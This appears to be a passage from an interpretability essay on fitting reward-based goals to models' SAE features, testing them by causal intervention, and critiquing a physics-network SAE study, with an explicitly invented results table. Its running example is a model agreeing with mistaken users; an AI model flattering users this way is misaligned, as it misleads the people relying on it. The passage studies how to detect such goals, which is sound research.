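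Chalmers describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues that tested both what information a network's activations carried and whether the network used it. They trained a network on the board game Othello and found directions in its activations that showed which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activation for one square from black to white, the network chose moves that suited a white piece there, which is good evidence that it uses the representation. Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which made Claude talk about the bridge obsessively, provides the same kind of evidence. Neither result concerns a goal, since a model that talks about the bridge when that feature is amplified needn't have wanted to do so before.

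For a fitted goal, the intervention has to test the model's choices, and the fitted reward can predict in advance how much they should change. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and the fitted goal assigns one feature 1.5 units of reward for agreement, where each unit multiplies the odds by *e*. Removing that feature's contribution should divide the odds by about 4.5, so agreement should drop to 25%. If it stays at 60%, the feature may only track whether the response is agreeable, while something else causes the agreement. The fitted reward could still predict the model's choices, so the goal would still describe the model's behavior, but the claim about that feature would fail. Removing random features with similar activity would show how much of any drop comes from general damage.

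The intervention has to be made in the system under study. Removing a feature from a scoring network like Beigi and colleagues' changes the reward by exactly that feature's contribution as a matter of algebra, so the change is not evidence about the system itself.

*PhysSAE* at first seems to show that a causal effect can be stable when features are not. Patil and colleagues trained small networks to solve six physics equations, such as the heat equation, with three seeds per equation. They then trained three SAEs, each with 512 features, on the 128-dimensional last hidden layer of every network. The features hardly recurred across SAE seeds. The average cosine similarity after matching was between 0.33 and 0.37, and only 1% to 2% of pairs were above 0.7. Random directions in 128 dimensions would have a similarity of up to about 0.27.

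Patil and colleagues then removed one feature's contribution at a time from the hidden layer and measured its footprint, the fraction of positions and times that account for 80% of the change in the output. For the heat equation, SAE features had an average footprint of 0.165, compared with 0.700 for principal components, the directions of greatest variance. They report that the footprint was stable even though the features weren't, and conclude that the localized effect is a property of the network and not of any particular dictionary.

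Patil and colleagues report stability across seeds of the physics network, not of the SAE. Their algorithm uses only the first of the three SAEs for its interventions, so the experiment doesn't test whether the choice of SAE affects the result. The other two SAEs already existed, so comparing their footprints would have required no new training. Patil and colleagues put the standard deviation across network seeds below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table they refer to shows spreads from 0.11 to 0.33. Those spreads apparently also include differences between physical concepts, so the table neither confirms nor refutes the figure.

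Even the missing comparison might have been uninformative. The networks' output is a linear function of the last hidden layer, so removing a feature changes the output by the feature's activation times a constant. The feature's footprint therefore matches where the feature is active. Every SAE had the same sparsity penalty, and features with similar sparsity tend to have similar footprints whatever they represent.

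The controls are also hard to interpret. Patil and colleagues compare the chosen features with similarly active ones, and define the comparison so that a negative number favors the chosen features. But the number is positive for four of the six equations, and they describe positive numbers as favorable. Either the definition or the description must be wrong. They also claim that the SAE features had the smallest footprints throughout, but a simpler sparse dictionary did better on three equations. *PhysSAE* therefore gives good evidence that dictionaries vary with the seed, but almost none that a causal measure holds up despite that variation.

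### Ten invented fits

Suppose a team follows the procedure for a chat model and gets the results below. All the numbers are invented.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Average correlation of reward values between fits, held-out responses | 0.97 (distance 0.12) |
| The same, on a different kind of conversation | 0.82 (distance 0.30) |
| Share of one fit's directions that another fit's ten main directions capture | 90% |
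| Share of weight on features that reappear in the other fits | 40% |
| Share of the raw-activation reward that the features miss | 12% |
| Preferences predicted correctly, trained and untrained network | 82% and 62% |
| Agreement with mistaken users after removing the recurring feature for it | From 60% to 30% (predicted 25%) |

The 0.97 correlation between fits and the 40% share of weight on recurring features can be used together to estimate how similar the rest of the goal is across fits. Suppose the shares of weight are also shares of the reward's variance, that the recurring features contribute exactly the same in every fit, and that their contribution is unrelated to the rest. Then the correlation between two fits is 0.4 + 0.6*r*, where *r* is the correlation between the parts that come from non-recurring features. For this to equal 0.97, *r* must be 0.95. The non-recurring features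 must therefore add up to nearly the same thing in every fit, even though each fit divides it among features differently.

The team could report that, in conversations like the test set, the model's choices fit a reward whose values hardly depend on the dictionary. It could name the recurring features and say that they account for about 40% of the weight. It could add that removing the feature for agreement with mistaken users changed the model's behavior about as much as predicted, which makes this the best-supported entry on the list.

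For the other 60%, a description of the goal can report the combined effect, and explain it by testing written descriptions of qualities on pairs of responses, as Movva and colleagues did. It should not list the features by name, even though each name would come with a precise weight. If the reward rises by a similar amount in all ten fits whenever a response adds needless caveats, that is a finding about the goal, even if no two dictionaries have the same feature for it.

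The drop to 0.82 limits how far these findings extend. If most of it came from pairs of dictionaries with different training text, the team would know that the text determines how the goal generalizes, and could collect preferences from the new kind of conversation to find out which generalization is right. Until then, predictions about such conversations depend on which dictionary is used. The team should report the 12% that the features miss next to the list, since it may include a concern that none of the ten dictionaries can express.

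People who believe in true units would say the team has found at most 40% of the goal. People who regard a goal as a pattern in behavior would accept nearly all of it for familiar conversations and care mostly about the 0.82. The team doesn't have to settle that dispute, as long as it states in its report which of its claims rest on reward values, which on shared directions, and which on named features.
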